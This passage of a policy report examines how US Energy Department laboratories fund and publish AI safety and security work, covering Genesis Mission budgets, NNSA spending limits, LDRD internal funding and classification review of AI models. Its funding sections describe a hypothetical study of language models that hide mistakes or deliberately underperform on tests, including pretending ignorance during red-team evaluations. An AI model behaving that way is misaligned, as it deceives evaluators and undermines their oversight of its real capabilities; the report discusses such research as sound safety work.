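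No agency appears to have responded publicly to the proposal. In section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization act, Congress had already declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Williams wrote in September 2026 that AI can support human experts in the weapons program but never replace them. Neither statement sets a test that an AI tool must pass before weapons designers use it.

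## How Congress and the department pay for the work

Several government accounts fund the laboratories' AI safety and security work, and nearly all of them also pay for something much larger. It's usually easy to find an account's size but hard to find how much of it goes to safety.

### Where the money comes from

The Office of Science pays for most of the open work. Congress gave it $8.25 billion for fiscal year 2026, which ended that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department awarded Argonne $30 million for ModCon, the Genesis consortium that contains the safety and evaluation teams. That sum also covers the consortium's model builders, and Zhang doesn't break it down by team.

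Funding for the Genesis research projects is easier to estimate. The ten July projects on protecting AI or scientific computing can receive at most $7.5 million together. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, puts the $60 million Prometheus award at about a fifth of the funding for all 278 projects, so the total is around $300 million. These ten are 3.6 percent of the projects but can receive at most about 2.5 percent of the money. In October the department announced $30 million over three years for four testbeds for robotics and autonomous science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

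NNSA has far more to spend. It received $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, of which $20.4 billion went to its Weapons Activities account. That account funds ASC, the weapons simulation program, including its work on assuring AI. A smaller account, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, funds NNSA's counterterrorism office, whose senior official spoke publicly about the tests of Claude. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.085 billion for the nonproliferation account in fiscal year 2027, $305 million less than the president requested.

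These totals are too large to reveal how much is spent on AI safety. A tenth of one percent of the weapons account, about $20 million, would pay for a team many times the size of the eight-person Genesis safety team, but nobody could see it in the total. Assurance is also hard to separate from ordinary weapons work, because a scientist who compares a surrogate with the full code may be both checking the AI and designing a part.

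Other agencies pay for some of the work, including research at Oak Ridge's CAISER, though the center's founding announcement didn't give the amounts. Agencies that fund research usually want to learn about their own equipment, which helps explain why CAISER spends so much time on drones, face recognition and malware. The Defense Department could become a much bigger source of money. It said in July that it was on track to commit over $200 million to Genesis from its fiscal 2026 funds and over $1.3 billion from 2027, but AIP's account doesn't specify how much the laboratories would receive or whether any of it is for safety.

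Finally, Congress sometimes provides one-time money outside the yearly budget. The budget act of July 2025 included $115 million for NNSA to speed up its missions with AI, as well as the $150 million for "transformational" models that helped start Genesis. The department used most of the $150 million to clean and prepare scientific data. One-time money suits a job like that, or buying equipment, but it's a poor way to fund testing because companies keep releasing new models and each one needs testing.

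### What the Genesis figures count

President Trump's executive order didn't commit any money to the Genesis Mission. Since then, officials have announced sums from $250 million to more than $5 billion, which measure different things and partly overlap.

| Amount | Announced | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $320 million | December 2025 | Awards for models, computing and data, mostly at the national laboratories |
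| $293 million | March 2026 | The department's main call for Genesis proposals |
| Over $250 million | July 2026 | Money from the department's budget for research awards |
| Over $800 million | July 2026 | Contributions from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium |
| Over $5 billion | July 2026 | Commitments by federal agencies |
| $2.5 billion | November 2026 | Commitments by companies |

Zhang found that the first $320 million in awards seemed to mix new work with programs the department had already planned, and some of the competitions had opened in 2024, before Genesis existed. The awards included $40 million for the American Science Cloud. Gil announced a separate $320 million in March 2026, but AIP's *The Week of March 30, 2026* (2026) describes that as research funding for the Office of Science in general.

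The March call for proposals came from the Office of Science and five of the department's energy and cleanup offices, but not NNSA, according to NJIT's *The Genesis Mission*. IFP says most of the money for the first awards and the call came from the department's regular yearly appropriations or from LDRD, the research money that laboratories raise by charging their other projects.

The $5 billion is the least useful of these figures for judging what the laboratories can spend. It covers 20 agencies and includes future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities as well as research awards, according to *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026) from UIDP, an association of universities and companies. An agency can apparently contribute a dataset it already owns. If the total includes everything the Defense Department announced, that department accounts for about 30 percent of it, mostly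 in fiscal 2027 money.

The companies' $2.5 billion consists of computing, model access, tokens and other help (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Google's part includes $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. A safety team could usefully spend those credits on attacking Google's models thousands of times, but it couldn't use them to pay a scientist to read the answers.

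### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

In April 2026 the president asked Congress for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal year 2027, a cut of 13 percent. He also asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate the department's Genesis work. The $1.2 billion was for three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, named Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and for some quantum computing (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). The department would have taken it from money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects under President Biden. So even if Congress had approved the full amount, little or none would have gone directly to safety research, although the machines could have run safety experiments.

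The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May with no funding for the new office. It offered $60 million for Lux and Equinox instead, and AIP reports that the committee refused to fund any more AI supercomputers at the laboratories until it better understood what they would cost to house and run. The committee also rejected the cut to the Office of Science and proposed $8.525 billion. It calls this a $125 million increase over a 2026 "program level" of $8.4 billion, but the increase is $275 million over the $8.25 billion in the Congressional Research Service's figures.

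The committee supported Genesis but required the department to keep Genesis work in line with the original purpose of the programs that pay for it, according to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, a newsletter for biology societies. The committee also kept limits on "reprogramming", which means moving money to a different use after Congress has allotted it. The department may reprogram money only for unforeseen needs, not to start something new.

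In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would limit Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices to about $467.8 million. That limit isn't directly comparable to the president's $1.2 billion request, which was mostly for supercomputers, because it applies to Genesis work more broadly. The department could also spend less than the limit.

As of late November, Congress hadn't passed a final bill, and the department was running at its 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that the Mission was "limited by funding" and that he had no higher priority than Congress. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that he also wants lawmakers to establish Genesis in law. Supporters of FASST wanted their program established in law too, with as much as $2.4 billion a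 year, but got neither.

### Whether other research is paying for Genesis

The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (April 2026) warned scientists that the department would redirect about 10 percent of the Office of Science's existing research budgets to Genesis. Researchers who relied on ordinary grants would face stiffer competition just as many of their awards were ending.

The society's figure is plausible if "research budgets" means money for research itself, not for building and running large machines. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)*, a set of department slides (Rameika, 2026), shows that research takes 35 percent of the $1.235 billion budget for high energy physics and 23 percent of the $866 million for nuclear physics. Ten percent of that research money would be about $43 million for high energy physics and $20 million for nuclear physics. If the whole office spent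 35 percent of its $8.4 billion on research, a tenth of that would be $294 million, almost exactly the size of the Genesis call. The match is partly luck, since other offices also contributed to the call, but it shows that the society's claim is about the right size.

Facility costs, as well as Genesis, are reducing the money available for grants. The heads of the Office of Science's divisions said in March that their facilities were taking a larger share of the budget each year, so a physicist who loses a grant in 2026 may lose it because of the cost of running an accelerator.

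In a November interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission. In March, he had said the department was on track to commit research money faster than usual, and other officials had said funding might return to researchers through later Genesis awards.

Gil could be right about the total while the scientists are right about their own fields. Universities lead most of the July projects, so a good deal of the money went back to researchers, but they had to propose work that uses AI. If most of the money came from regular appropriations, as IFP reports, Genesis must have displaced some other work, except where the department put the Genesis name on AI projects it already planned to fund. The department could settle much of this by publishing, for each program, the number and value of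 new and renewed grants before and after Genesis began. The House committee's condition about original purposes suggests its members also saw a risk of diversion.

A related dispute concerns research across the government. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis shouldn't replace the work of other research agencies (*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). On the day the White House announced the $5 billion, its senior science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

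The president's 2027 request would cut mathematics and computing research in the Office of Science, which could also weaken AI assurance. Many methods for estimating a simulation's errors come from that research, and a program that builds hundreds of surrogate models needs more of it.

### Section 3117, clause by clause

Section 3117 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also restricts how NNSA may spend its AI money, by adding section 4816 to the Atomic Energy Defense Act. The text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*.

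From fiscal year 2026 on, subsection (a) of the new section lets NNSA spend its AI funding only in support of its "nuclear security missions". The restriction covers AI research and development, programs that develop or manage uses of AI, and the computers and buildings that support them. The provision doesn't define the missions, but testing whether a chatbot can help someone build a bomb clearly fits, and so does checking a surrogate that warhead designers use. Because the restriction covers computers, NNSA can't buy a supercomputer for general AI research.

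Subsection (b) limits how broadly that restriction can be read. Paragraph (1) clarifies that other parts of the Energy Department and other federal agencies may still set up lasting AI research programs for national security.

Paragraph (2) lets such a program use NNSA's resources, including those of the weapons laboratories and production plants, on two conditions. Under (A), the user must be outside the Energy Department and pay the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities. Under (B), the work must not interfere with the nuclear security mission of the laboratory or plant. The rest of section 3117 only updates the act's table of contents.

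The president asked to raise the weapons account by 35 percent in 2027, and without a restriction like this one, the government could gradually come to use the account to fund any AI project loosely connected to security. But the restriction also means that NNSA's laboratories, which have some of the best computers in the government, need another sponsor for AI safety research that isn't about nuclear security.

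### Who could pay for a study of deceptive models

Suppose scientists at Livermore want to study whether language models deceive the people who use them, for example by hiding mistakes or deliberately doing badly on tests so that examiners underestimate their abilities. The study has no particular connection to nuclear weapons. It would cost $2 million, with $1.4 million for staff and $600,000 for computer time, electricity and space.

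NNSA couldn't pay for the study in this form, because subsection (a) limits its AI money to nuclear security. It could pay for a narrower version on how to detect when a model pretends not to know something about weapons during a red-team test. Otherwise, NNSA will wrongly conclude that such a model is safe. Much of the method would work equally well on questions about chemistry or software, but the scientists might have trouble publishing it if they had developed it on classified questions.

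An outside agency such as the Defense Department could pay for the general study through a Strategic Partnership Project. It would have to pay the whole $2 million, since NNSA couldn't donate the $600,000 in computing. Livermore would also have to schedule the experiments around its weapons simulations. The agency would have the strongest case if the study belonged to its own lasting AI program, because the text refers to an "enduring" program or activity. An AI company could also offer to pay, but it's less clear that its study would count as part of a national security program.

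The Office of Science is the hardest case. Paragraph (1) protects its right to run its own AI program, but the permission in paragraph (2) to use NNSA's resources at full cost doesn't cover it because it is part of the Energy Department. The office may still be allowed to use those resources, because subsection (a) restricts NNSA's money and the office would be spending its own. The main doubt is whether it could use machines that NNSA paid for. A cautious solution would be for the office to pay Livermore's scientists from its own funds and run the experiments on Frontier, its supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

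The provision gives the Air Force a clearer right to use Livermore's computers for this study than it gives another office of the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory. Congress could fix this by extending the full-cost permission to the rest of the department. NNSA would still be reimbursed, and weapons work would still come first.

### The Technology Modernization Fund award

The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems, awarded NNSA $28,372,000 for a project that began in December 2025. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes the award, which is one of the few with AI testing as a stated purpose.

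Most of the description of this $28 million item covers work other than AI security, though the title could suggest otherwise. One part improves FireGuard, a service that tracks wildfires, some of which threaten nuclear sites. FireGuard will use machine learning to draw the edges of a fire, so that analysts can check maps instead of making them. Another part moves Turbo FRMAC, a program for assessing radiation after an accident or attack, from desktop computers to the cloud, where it can exchange data with other emergency software.

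Only the remaining part covers testing AI models, and it also covers building and deploying them. The fund doesn't publish how much each part receives. By April 2026 it had transferred 37 percent of the award, about $10.5 million, and NNSA had committed $7,788,750 of that amount, also without a public breakdown by part.

According to the fund, NNSA needed the money because its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". President Biden had directed NNSA in a 2024 memorandum to seek this capability by February 2025, ten months before the project began. NNSA had tested Claude by then, but testing one company's models over many months is much easier than keeping up with every major release. NNSA could publish the amount for AI testing without revealing anything about the tests, and Congress could then judge whether it was enough.

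## Laboratory Directed Research and Development as seed money

A laboratory also controls some research money through Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). It adds a charge to the work it does for others and spends the proceeds on projects its leaders select. The laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Some of that money went to AI security research at Oak Ridge.

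The practice began under the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, which wanted the laboratories to be able to pursue new science immediately and keep their best people. The department made the practice a formal program in 1985 and gave the program its current name in 1991.

### From the charge to the final report

The laboratory adds up its operating and equipment costs for the year, including work for other agencies and for companies but excluding major construction and LDRD itself. It then charges all of this work at the same percentage rate. At 6 percent, an agency that orders $1 million of research pays about $60,000 more for LDRD. These rules come from the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order approved on August 5.

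Next, the laboratory asks its scientists for proposals. Livermore updates its research priorities before each year's call, and its leaders spend a combined 3,000 hours reviewing the proposals, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026). At Lawrence Berkeley, the call for fiscal year 2025 drew 157 submissions. By January the laboratory was funding 109 projects worth $27.5 million, according to Berkeley Lab's *LDRD Program Announces FY25 Projects* (2025). The success rate may look high partly because some submissions came from projects already under way. At the Thomas Jefferson laboratory, for example, a project has to compete again every year and loses any money left unspent at the end of the fiscal year, according to Jefferson Lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development*.

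Under the previous order, the department also had to review each project and agree to it before work began. The August order ended this requirement. The department's local office now approves a plan for the whole program at least every five years, or sooner if the laboratory significantly changes how it selects projects. As with the security order approved the same day, the old requirement can stay in force at a laboratory until its contract changes.

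The change should help AI security research, because a new kind of attack can appear at any time of year and a laboratory will need one fewer approval to start work on it. It also removes an outside check, but the department used that check to make sure projects complied with its policy, and the laboratories' own reviewers already judged the science.

Projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months. At the end, the laboratory sends a report to the department's archive of scientific and technical information, which handles the report according to its classification.

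A laboratory can't use LDRD to add money to a task that the department or another customer already funds. If NNSA is paying Livermore to test a commercial model for nuclear risk, Livermore can't use LDRD to put more people on the job. It could use LDRD to invent a better test, and the order allows it to do so with an AI company under a CRADA.

The Secretary of Energy must report to Congress on the program's spending by February 1 each year, under the U.S. Code's *Report on use of funds for certain research and development purposes*. The latest report is dated March 2026.

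### The legal limits

Congress moved the main limits on LDRD into a new part of the U.S. Code in December 2025. The Code's *Laboratory-directed Research and Development Programs* requires the Secretary of Energy to set aside for LDRD between 5 and 7 percent of the national security funding the department gives each of the three weapons laboratories. The research must be "creative and innovative" and must keep the laboratory strong in scientific fields related to defense.

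The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025) sets a maximum of 6 percent and no minimum for contractor-run laboratories in general. The U.S. Code's *Charges to individual program, project, or activity* (2025) bars a laboratory from charging any single program more than the legal maximum. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the department runs itself, has separate authority from a 2020 law, and its rate can't exceed the one available to the other laboratories.

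Contractors also run the weapons laboratories, so both ceilings seem to apply to them. The August order refers only to the limits Congress has set, so it doesn't resolve whether both apply. The question made no difference in 2025, when all three laboratories charged less than 6 percent.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose an imaginary laboratory has a cost base of $2 billion and charges 6 percent. It spends a fifth of its LDRD money on AI, and a twentieth of that on AI safety:

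- **LDRD:** $2 billion × 0.06 = $120 million
- **AI:** $120 million ÷ 5 = $24 million
- **AI safety:** $24 million ÷ 20 = $1.2 million

The $1.2 million is 0.06 percent of the cost base, so an agency that orders $1 million of research contributes about $600 to AI safety. At the 2025 average of about $380,000 per project, the $1.2 million would pay for three projects. Raising the safety share from a twentieth to a tenth would double the safety funding and reduce funding for the laboratory's other AI research by only about 5 percent.

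The two fractions are made up because neither laboratory's summary gives enough detail to calculate the real ones. Livermore sorts its projects into 11 research areas, none of which is AI, and Oak Ridge has an AI program but doesn't publish its cost separately.

### What the laboratories spent

The Department of Energy gives these figures for fiscal year 2025, from which the averages follow:

| Laboratory | Cost base | LDRD spending | Rate | Projects | Average per project |
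|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $4.84 billion | $265.4 million | 5.48% | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | $4.10 billion | $227.3 million | 5.54% | 443 | $513,000 |
| Livermore | $2.99 billion | $176.8 million | 5.92% | 247 | $716,000 |
| Oak Ridge | $2.13 billion | $65.4 million | 3.07% | 217 | $301,000 |
| Pacific Northwest | $1.58 billion | $47.4 million | 2.99% | 229 | $207,000 |
| All 17 | $23.69 billion | $1.01 billion | 4.25% | 2,648 | $380,000 |

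The weapons laboratories account for two-thirds of the spending because they are large and must meet the 5 percent minimum. Fermilab had the lowest rate, at 0.74 percent. Total spending, not adjusted for inflation, has risen 58 percent since fiscal year 2019, when it was $637 million according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports* page.

Project costs vary widely around the averages. Livermore's 17 feasibility studies cost roughly $100,000 each, while its 20 "strategic initiatives", which bring several disciplines together on one problem, averaged about $3.4 million.

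### AI security at Oak Ridge

LDRD paid for the AI program that CAISER, Oak Ridge's AI security center, grew out of. Oak Ridge started this laboratory-wide AI Initiative under David Womble. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiative established at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, Jenkins described it as an "internal investment". In Oak Ridge's *ORNL projects included in $67 million from DOE for AI in science*, Prasanna Balaprakash, who now leads the initiative, calls it "a lab-directed research and development investment". According to Oak Ridge's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research to study AI’s impacts*, CAISER "expands" the laboratory's long-standing AI initiative.

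It is less clear how much LDRD money went into the center itself. The founding announcement doesn't mention LDRD, but Oak Ridge's internal research fund paid for the Lantern tool and at least one other project by the center's leaders.

That project was "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale". Edmon Begoli, Amir Sadovnik, Balaprakash and two colleagues carried it out, and it ended in fiscal year 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) gives only the title and the names, because officials decided the results were controlled unclassified information. The title would fit Photon, the center's automated search for attacks, but the entry doesn't confirm a connection.

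Five other AI Initiative projects ended the same year. Oak Ridge doesn't give a cost for any of the six, though the 105 projects in the larger program they belong to averaged about $449,000 that year.

"Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications" was mostly about forecasting, though its title sounds the closest to AI safety. The team built models to predict weather, floods and the flow of water into reservoirs up to 30 days ahead. One model classified river floods correctly 92 percent of the time and storm surges 93 percent, but low-frequency surges only 80 percent. For the assurance work, the team estimated how uncertain the forecasts were and identified which inputs drove them. The uncertainty estimates matched the observed errors, which is useful to someone deciding how much water to release from a dam. The methods could probably help with other scientific models, though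 the flood results don't show how well.

Three projects used AI to defend other systems. In one, researchers built a simulated network called Cyberwheel and trained AI agents to place decoys in it. An attacker then went after a decoy and left the real server alone. The agents also worked in network layouts they hadn't seen in training. Another team worked on detecting attacks on vehicles and distinguishing them from ordinary faults.

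The third, DRIFT, put small attack-detecting models on cheap connected devices. The devices' local networks shared what their models had learned without sharing the raw data, and the combined models detected attacks better than models trained on a single network. The team also found that storing the models at lower numerical precision saved memory without making them less accurate at classifying traffic, but this test did not measure resistance to attack.

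The sixth project aimed for "credible, trustworthy" discovery of materials. The researchers explored a Microsoft model that proposes crystal structures and developed ways to check its results with simulations and laboratory data. Such checks are good scientific practice, but "trustworthy" here means that the predicted materials are realistic.

Only one of the six projects was mainly about weaknesses in AI models, and its results are not public. The list leaves out projects that were still running.

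Some of the initiative's work has attracted outside money. The department chose six projects that Oak Ridge led or co-led for a $67 million round of AI research awards lasting up to three years, and Balaprakash said the initiative had supported several of them. Olivera Kotevska, who later helped design the SelfGrader guardrail, leads one of the six, which is about training shared models while protecting each institution's data. Balaprakash didn't say which projects had received LDRD money, so Kotevska's may not have.

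### Language models at Livermore

Livermore has worked more directly on the safety of language models. Its scientist Bhavya Kailkhura helped a group led by Lehigh University develop TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness. The group tested 16 language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on eight aspects of trustworthiness using 30 public datasets, according to the laboratory. Livermore lists its article on this research under Laboratory Directed Research and Development, which suggests that the program paid for at least some of Livermore's part, but the article doesn't give an amount.

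TrustLLM is a sensible use of a small internal fund. Livermore contributed one expert to a large outside project and gained experience with tests it could adapt for its own models. But companies have since replaced the models in the study many times, so the scores are of very little use for judging the models Livermore's scientists use now.

Livermore also uses LDRD to build AI systems. In 2025 its researchers were deploying AI agents on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers to automate fusion experiments. The laboratory can also use LDRD to study how such agents fail, without waiting for a sponsor to request it.

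### Whether the charge is fair to sponsors

Customers outside the department paid about $174 million of LDRD costs in 2025, or 17 percent. This estimate applies each laboratory's rate to its outside work. About $77 million of it came from Sandia's outside customers, mostly the Defense Department.

The House Appropriations Committee objected to this arrangement in its report on the fiscal year 2001 spending bill, arguing that LDRD came "off the top" of every program and so was completely protected while other research had to compete. It wanted a 4 percent limit and a separate budget line for LDRD. Congress set the limit at 6 percent that year.

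The committee criticized the charge again in its report on the 2004 bill, this time calling it a "tax". It worried that laboratory directors could mix defense and civilian money, which Congress keeps apart. Only a little more than half of the agencies that pay for work at the laboratories had told the committee's investigators that they could reliably certify that LDRD was consistent with their own spending laws. Most signed the required statement anyway, because they saw "no real alternative".

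These complaints are more than 20 years old, but the basic arrangement hasn't changed much. A laboratory must tell an agency in advance how much it will charge for LDRD, and an agency that needs Sandia's engineers can't realistically refuse. By paying, the agency acknowledges that it benefits from LDRD, and the Secretary relies partly on these acknowledgments when he assures Congress that the research benefits the agencies.

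The laboratories also sort their projects by relevance to defense, civilian and homeland security missions, and confirm that the customers in each category get at least as much relevant research as they paid for. But a project can be relevant to all three missions, and this test is easy to pass if a laboratory counts the project's full cost in every category.

AI security research is among the easier LDRD work to defend on these grounds. The Air Force, Homeland Security and NNSA all use AI models that someone might poison or fool, and all would benefit from a better way to detect this. None of them has much reason to pay the whole cost of research that also helps the other two. A charge shared among sponsors is a reasonable way to fund it, as long as they can see the results.

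### What three years can pay for

LDRD can be faster than the alternatives. Livermore can start a one-year feasibility study midyear, while a new program in the federal budget has to wait for Congress. LDRD also helps with hiring. Oak Ridge spent $7.6 million in 2025 on 44 projects meant to bring in or develop particular people, such as early-career scientists and new staff with skills the laboratory lacked. Even the House committee called discretionary research "crucial" to attracting and keeping scientists.

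As further evidence, Livermore reports that LDRD receives about 6 percent of the lab's funding but played a key role in about 60 percent of the patents the lab received in 2025. This comparison makes the program look better than it should, because LDRD funds new ideas, while much of Livermore's other money goes to maintaining weapons and running facilities, which produce fewer patentable inventions.

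The best argument for LDRD is that it can pay for research no sponsor has requested. The $2 million study of deceptive language models, which NNSA couldn't fund directly in its general form, would cost about $667,000 a year over three years, slightly less than Livermore's average LDRD project. The study would also fit the program's rules fairly well, since a weapons laboratory that relies on AI needs to know whether a model is hiding its mistakes.

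It is legally unclear whether section 3117, which limits NNSA's AI spending to nuclear security, still applies to LDRD money raised through charges on NNSA's work. Most of Livermore's LDRD money comes from these charges, and the August order doesn't address the question. Even if the limit does apply, Livermore could use some of the about $39 million in LDRD charges that its other customers paid in 2025, provided it tracked the two sources separately.

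But laboratories aren't completely free to choose their projects. Oak Ridge says its main LDRD initiatives were aligned with "emerging sponsor needs", and *2025 LDRD Annual Report* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that Argonne uses the program to develop ideas far enough to seek support. This approach is sensible because LDRD money runs out, but it also favors subjects that an agency is likely to fund later, such as protecting drones and networks, over deceptive models, which have fewer obvious sponsors.

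Three years is long enough to invent a test for deception and try it on several generations of models. But LDRD isn't meant for the routine work of running a successful test on each new model. NNSA could take over the part that concerns nuclear weapons, and CAISI might want the rest, though neither has to. Without a sponsor, the scientists would move to other projects and the test would soon be out of date.

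## Classification review and publication

Oak Ridge finished its study of vulnerabilities in AI models in 2025, but the public can see only the title and the researchers' names. The laboratories do publish most of their AI research, after staff check that it reveals nothing they must protect. The Department of Energy (DOE) has detailed rules for these checks and for making published papers free to read. It wrote most of the rules for documents, and they fit a trained AI model poorly.

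### From draft to public release

Lantern, the Oak Ridge paper on fooling image classifiers, is a good example. There is no public file on its review, but the rules set out what a paper like it must go through.

The authors first ask whether the draft might contain classified information. Lantern attacks ordinary image classifiers, which aren't a classified subject. If it had attacked a classifier that weapons designers use, the authors would have had to mark every page of the draft with the highest classification it might need and protect it at that level until someone reviewed it.

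That reviewer is usually a "derivative classifier", who checks whether a document contains anything that the department has already listed as classified. These lists are in classification guides. The department had 128 guides in 2022, according to DOE's *Department of Energy 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* (2022). Under the federal regulation *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI* (eCFR), derivative classifiers may judge only subjects they know well and must retrain every two years. They can be contractor employees, so the reviewer of a Los Alamos paper may well work at the same laboratory.

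Public release requires a more senior reviewer. Under DOE's order *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), the laboratory's Classification Officer, or a derivative classifier with written permission, must review any document in a classified subject area before it goes to the public or to Congress. The order still seems to be in force, since it isn't among the eight that DOE replaced with its new security order in August 2026. Authors can't avoid a review by saying that they found everything on the internet because, according to the regulation, the open literature may contain information that is still classified.

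The laboratories don't seem to publish how long a review usually takes. The regulation sets time limits only for cases where no classification guide covers the subject, which is more likely in a new field. The department's Director of Classification has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance already classifies the information. If it doesn't, the director has 90 days from receiving the document to make a new ruling. Until then, the laboratory must protect the document as at least Secret. Three months is a long wait for a paper about an attack on a current AI model, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

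The next checks are for information that is sensitive but not classified. Export-control rules restrict sharing certain technical information with foreign countries and citizens, and controlled unclassified information has its own restrictions. The department also keeps a "risk matrix" of sensitive research topics. If the work falls under a restricted topic, DOE's order *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026) requires the laboratory to notify the office that funded the work and the office that oversees the laboratory before publishing. The order doesn't say that the laboratory must wait for permission. It also doesn't list the topics, so it's unclear from the order which AI subjects are on the matrix.

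Patents also have to be considered before publication, because publishing an invention can destroy the right to patent it abroad. For software such as Lantern, the concern is mostly commercial. For some nuclear inventions, the department must also decide whether the patent application needs a secrecy order, which would stop the inventor from publishing.

The laboratory then gives the paper a release number. At Los Alamos these begin with LA-UR, for "unlimited release", while Livermore's begin with LLNL and Sandia's with SAND. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018), the laboratory's guide for its own reviewers, has the number LA-UR-18-21417 and the words "Approved for public release" on its cover. Its title page still has "LA-UR-18-xxxxx", apparently left over from before the laboratory assigned a number. The cover also warns that Los Alamos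 doesn't guarantee the technical correctness of what it releases, so a release number shows only that a paper is safe to publish.

After that, the authors can post the paper on arXiv, the free archive where most AI researchers share their work. The department must also receive a copy or a link for its own archive.

### Public access and its limits

The archive belongs to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). The current order on what goes into it took effect for the department on August 5, 2026. It replaced a version from October 2024, which can still apply at a laboratory until that laboratory's contract changes.

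Federal policy has moved toward faster public access to research papers. A 2013 White House memorandum let publishers keep papers behind a paywall for about a year, and a 2022 memorandum ended that delay. The department adopted the 2022 policy in its June 2023 Public Access Plan, which the August order carries out. Authors must send OSTI the accepted version of a journal article by the day the journal publishes it, according to the University of Oregon's *DOE Data Management*. The order reduces paperwork by letting OSTI collect freely available papers automatically.

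The order requires the department to release results "immediately", but it defines the word as "as soon as practicable following publication" and protects contractors from penalties for practical delays. For journal papers, the policy affects how soon people can read them for free after publication. It doesn't force a laboratory to publish a paper it would rather withhold, and all legal limits on sensitive information override it.

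| Kind of result | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted papers, technical reports and software | OSTI makes them public |
| Unclassified reports with access limits | OSTI keeps them for people allowed to see them |
| Classified reports and controlled nuclear information | The laboratory sends them to OSTI over a separate secure network |
| Protected data from work with companies | The public may have to wait until the protection ends |
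| Drafts, preliminary results and progress reports written for management | They don't count as scientific information under the order, so OSTI doesn't collect them |

The last two rows matter for AI safety. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) lists several laws under which data from such work can stay private, including those on CRADAs and small-business grants. If NNSA receives test results only as a management update, they may never reach the archive, even if they are unclassified.

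Since October 2025, research projects have also needed a plan for sharing their data. If researchers can't share the data, the plan should explain how someone could validate and replicate the results in another way. This is a good requirement for AI safety research because laboratories often have to withhold the most important data.

### When harmless facts add up

Unclassified facts can become classified when combined, so a reviewer can't just check a document one sentence at a time. The department recognizes two ways this can happen. In "association", a few facts, usually two, reveal something classified when connected. In "compilation", a large collection of facts becomes classified because of its selection, arrangement or completeness. In a 2005 newsletter, DOE's Office of Classification called these two of the most difficult concepts in classification.

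If a company publicly sells an alloy and a laboratory publicly reports buying some, neither fact is secret. But a document that connects the purchase to a particular warhead part might be secret as an association. A list of every alloy the laboratory bought over 20 years might be secret as a compilation, even if it never mentions a warhead.

Reviewers can't check every combination of facts. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs, and at a minute per pair, checking them would take one person about four working years. Classification guides therefore list the associations that matter, but a language model can make associations that no guide lists.

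If no guide covers a compilation of nuclear information, only the Director of Classification can rule that it is classified. That makes sense for an occasional unusual report, but AI researchers routinely assemble huge collections. A training set might contain every unclassified report a laboratory has produced.

DOE's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its policy on chatbots and similar tools, touches on this. Staff must consider whether each prompt, "independent or aggregated", meets the limits on what a tool may receive. So a scientist who gives a chatbot fifty individually harmless reports must consider what they reveal together. If unsure about classification, the scientist must first ask a derivative classifier or another expert. But the policy doesn't explain when a training set becomes a compilation or how to tell.

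### Whether a trained model is classified

If a laboratory trains a model on classified reports, the reports stay classified, but it's less clear how to handle the model. Someone might get it to reveal a secret by asking the right question, even though nobody can read the secret directly in its weights.

A file of model weights seems to count as a document, which Los Alamos defines to include computer memory, programs and any other digital record. It is hard to review because a derivative classifier can't compare billions of numbers with a classification guide the way they would a sentence. Questioning the model would help only a little, because classified information might appear in the next answer even if it was absent from the previous 10,000.

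The cautious approach is to classify the model at least as highly as anything in its training data. The department's AI policy suggests this approach, since it requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use for training and to limit access to a model according to how sensitive the data are. But the policy doesn't say that a model's weights inherit the classification of its training data, and it excludes AI that is part of a "national security system", a category that probably covers most of the networks where weapons scientists would use such a model. The latest change to the policy in the public record is an administrative one that DOE made in January 2026.

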